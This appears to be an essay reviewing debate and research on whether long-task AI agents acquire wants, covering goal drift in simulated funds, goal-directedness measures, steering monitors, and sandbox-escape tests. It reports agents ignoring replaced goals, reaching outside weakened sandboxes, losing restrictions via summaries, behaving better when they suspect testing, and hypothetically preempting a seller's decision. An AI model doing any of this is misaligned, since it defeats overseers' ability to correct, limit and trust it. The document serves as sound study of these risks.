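Suppose the same model runs two agents in a house sale, one for the seller and one for the buyer. The seller's agent keeps pushing the price up, and the buyer's agent keeps pushing it down. The model can't want both, yet each agent is as persistent as a human negotiator, and anyone dealing with the seller's agent would be wise to treat it as wanting a high price. So it seems right to treat the model and its loop as one system when predicting what will happen. Looking at the model alone is still useful for deciding what to repair, because it shows that the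 target came from the prompt.

Christiano's defenders pointed out that people wrote the prompt and scaffold for the agents of 2023, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. Whoever writes the prompt can change the target, they argued, so there is less reason to fear a hidden or unintended one. This reply is aimed at step 4. A defender of Soares agreed that an agent whose wants people could see and change would be very safe, but said that it would still want things. Both sides thought the reply would weaken if an agent's abilities came mainly from reinforcement learning rather than the prompt. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the reply is weaker today than when Christiano's defenders first made it.

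It also assumes that the agent will let somebody change the prompt. Suppose the seller is thinking of accepting a lower price, and the scaffold queries the model for the action that would bring in the most money. An accurate answer might be to reject the buyer's offer before the seller can accept it. The model could give that answer without wanting anything, just as the thermostat with a long list of options could disable its dial. An editable prompt keeps people in charge only if something in the model or the scaffold rules out such actions.

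Another objection is to step 2. Suppose a job takes six months, and a person rates each hour's work by how much it seems to help. An agent trained on those ratings would aim for the rater's approval an hour from now, and the job might still get done. Companies work a bit like this, since employees who mostly want to satisfy their managers can together carry out a ten-year plan. A critic replied that the company still depends on what its members want. That is true, but none of them has to want the ten-year result. The objector accepted that an agent trained on hourly ratings might perform worse than one trained on final results, which would give developers a reason to prefer training on final results, the riskier design.

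A later reviewer of Soares's post accepted the link between long tasks and wanting but listed some ways to avoid step 5. An agent might also want to act with integrity, and that might outweigh its other wants when they conflict. Its wants might not extend to situations where betraying people would pay off. Or people could keep a human in the loop instead of building fully autonomous agents. The reviewer thought the post's main insight was that investors who complain that AI can't yet run a company by itself have noticed the same thing as safety researchers who are relieved that it isn't pursuing long-term goals. As AI gets closer to doing what the investors want, the researchers lose their reason for relief.

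### Goals as models of how the world should be

Soares's definition covers when to credit a system with a goal, but not what form the goal takes. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Richard Ngo has since suggested that goals take the form of goal-models, which are like world models except that they represent how the world should be. The usual alternative is a utility function, which scores every possible state of the world. Ngo calls utility functions global but shallow, because they can rank any two worlds but usually by simple features, such as how much people consume. Goal-models are local but deep; for example, an architect with a cathedral in mind knows how each part should fit with the rest, but may not know whether a 60% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 40% chance of another.

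Ngo connects this to Demski's distinction. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on track and adjusts, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. A chief executive who keeps a company on a steady upward path does something similar. But a school student who hopes to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and first has to select a plan that seems likely to work.

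When selection sets the course and control follows it, Ngo suggests, the standards people use to select may themselves come from another control process, in which they keep their lives in line with a picture of who they are. One commenter objected that even the student is controlling, in Demski's sense, because the student will have only one career. By contrast, a dancer who learns six dances and lets a coach pick the best is closer to selecting.

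The student is in much the same position as an agent whose usual method has just failed. While the hotel's records are copying smoothly, the agent can compare the two databases and fill in whatever is missing. Once the conversion program stops working, no small adjustment will help, and the agent needs another plan. It might take the first one that the model proposes. But if Ngo is right, comparing several plans would help most at this point, even though Soares's definition doesn't require it.

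A looped predictor may already use something like a goal-model, since the prompt can describe the finished job and the model then continues the text towards it. Another commenter gave the example of a predictor conditioned on winning, like those Douglas and colleagues studied. It has no utility function and may be unable to report its chance of winning, but it still plays fairly well. Ngo describes the idea as "fairly inchoate", and it doesn't yet yield testable predictions.

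### Whether agents keep to their targets

Since Soares's definition concerns only behaviour, researchers can test how well agents meet it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put a language model in charge of a simulated investment fund. They prompted it either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Every stock served one goal at the expense of the other. News stories and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal, but never ordered it to switch. If the agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its assigned goal when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

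When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 simulated quarters. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift for every model.

But an agent can pass this test just by repeating its first purchases. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 quarters as a step towards cutting emissions, then notice when that phase was over and switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. However, after 64 quarters, with emails urging it to stick with profit, it often failed to sell the wrong stocks it already had,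 and its score for this failure was 0.72.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, keeping the prompt equally long, agents drifted much less in most cases, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they cleared the conversation but kept the portfolio, agents no longer drifted more after longer phases. But when they replaced the agent's earlier outputs with random strings, agents did worse the more of these strings they had seen. The most likely explanation is that the models copied the pattern of their own past behaviour, as they may have done in the *BioBlue* experiments. However, most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

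This makes it harder to treat steady behavior as evidence that an agent wants something. An agent that buys low-emission stocks for 30 quarters may be choosing each purchase to meet its target, or it may be copying its earlier purchases. We can tell which only if conditions change so that repeating the old purchases would no longer meet the target.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added tests of this kind. In some of these tests, a model took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted.

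| Test | Which models kept to the current goal |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters under pressure | All except GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal and 10 more after it ended | Only GPT-5.1 did so consistently |
| A new goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters | The GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, but not Qwen3-235B or Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |

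After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most of the newer models could identify the right goal but only partly acted on it. They invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. So an agent can know its target, or at least state it, and still not return to it.

The last row of the table is relevant to the reply that whoever writes the prompt can change the target. Two of the models kept pursuing the old goal after Menon and colleagues replaced it. The test was slightly unnatural, because they edited the original instructions without telling the agent, and a new message announcing the change might well have worked better. But the result shows that the target of a looped predictor depends on the whole text, not only on the line that states the goal.

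Less drift is not always better. In another simulation, an agent in an emergency room had to put insured patients first, while critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at every step. Many people would want an agent to drift from that goal. Menon and colleagues also note that agents have been too inconsistent to carry out a long deception. They warn that agents that hold firmly to their goals would not have this limitation and might resist correction.

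Much longer runs can fail more suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. These meltdowns are not clearly linked to how full the model's context is. The survey also warns about the summaries that scaffolds write when the history gets too long. If a summary keeps the task but drops a restriction, the agent may work round a limit that it no longer has a record of.

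One remedy is to put a second controller in the loop. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift is hard to catch because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable, and a check at the end may come after a lot of wasted work. It therefore trains a separate steering agent to watch the worker and correct its course as it works. If this works, the combined system returns to its target more reliably than the worker does alone. That is another reason to treat the whole loop as the system, since its steadiness would come partly from the steering agent.

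### Ability and persistence

An agent that abandons a task may be unable to finish it, or may simply not be trying very hard. Earlier measures of goal-directedness often mixed the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of several papers, including *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which Everitt had co-written. They propose asking how much of its ability a model actually uses:

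goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10%, so one reading of an 8 cm block is off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is off by about 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do at full effort by testing each skill separately and then simulating 10,000 runs that used all of them. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, and the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it gains 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choices.

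Most models fell short of 1, even with at most five blocks to handle. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. Prompts designed to motivate the models helped only a little.

Some tasks also included obstacles. In one, 20% of the model's actions were replaced with random ones, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. In another, the tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Results were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests the score measures a general tendency.

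Everitt and colleagues also found that goal-directedness differed from task performance. This is only weak evidence against Soares's claim that success at long tasks and wanting are more or less the same thing, because a puzzle with five blocks has few surprises and a clever model can do well at it without much persistence. It is harder to see how ability could make up for a lack of persistence on a task that lasts for days.

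In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025) built short, inexpensive tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compared the scores with results on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A simple adaptability test, based on one from developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench. Soares would expect this if good programmers are good at changing course. But three of the other tests had correlations above 0.8, and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so general ability could explain much of the correlation. The method's predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large margins of error.

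All of these tests assess only agents' behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's route through a grid full of obstacles with the best possible route, and also uses probes to examine what the model represents while it chooses. Soares's argument doesn't need evidence about a model's internals, but such evidence is needed to tell whether a model meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

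### When the obstacle is a limit

Long tasks are less of a weakness for AI models than they were in 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

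If Soares is right, these agents should also want things more than their predecessors did, and the lower drift in newer models fits that. The worrying part is step 5, where people become an obstacle. Suppose the agent has no permission to open the folder that holds the last batch of the hotel's records. This stops the work just as a full disk does, and the agent may be able to get round it.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this at Anthropic. The agent gets a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what it can reach. The testers have deliberately weakened the sandbox and left something outside it that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

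Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. If older and newer models faced the same scenarios in the same loop, the improvement comes from a change in the model. But a revised test or scaffold could also have lowered the escape rate.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple changes to the model's surroundings, such as describing the sandbox and its rules or giving the model a way to report weaknesses, cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. A cut of that size would take a model that did so in 25% of cases down to 1%. Pushing past limits therefore depends on both the model and the loop, and developers can reduce it by changing either.

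The success of such simple measures suggests that the models often treated a limit as an ordinary obstacle because they hadn't been told otherwise. It also makes step 5 look less inevitable. Recent Claude models are more capable than earlier ones but misbehave far less often once outside the sandbox, so a model can get better at removing obstacles without disregarding limits more often. But a model may behave better when it suspects a test, so some of the improvement might disappear when it has no reason to suspect one.

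In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic reports that the model overstepped in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that it was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing an independent goal. So in ordinary use the model's target was the one users had asked for, contrary to the fear in step 4, and the problem was its methods.
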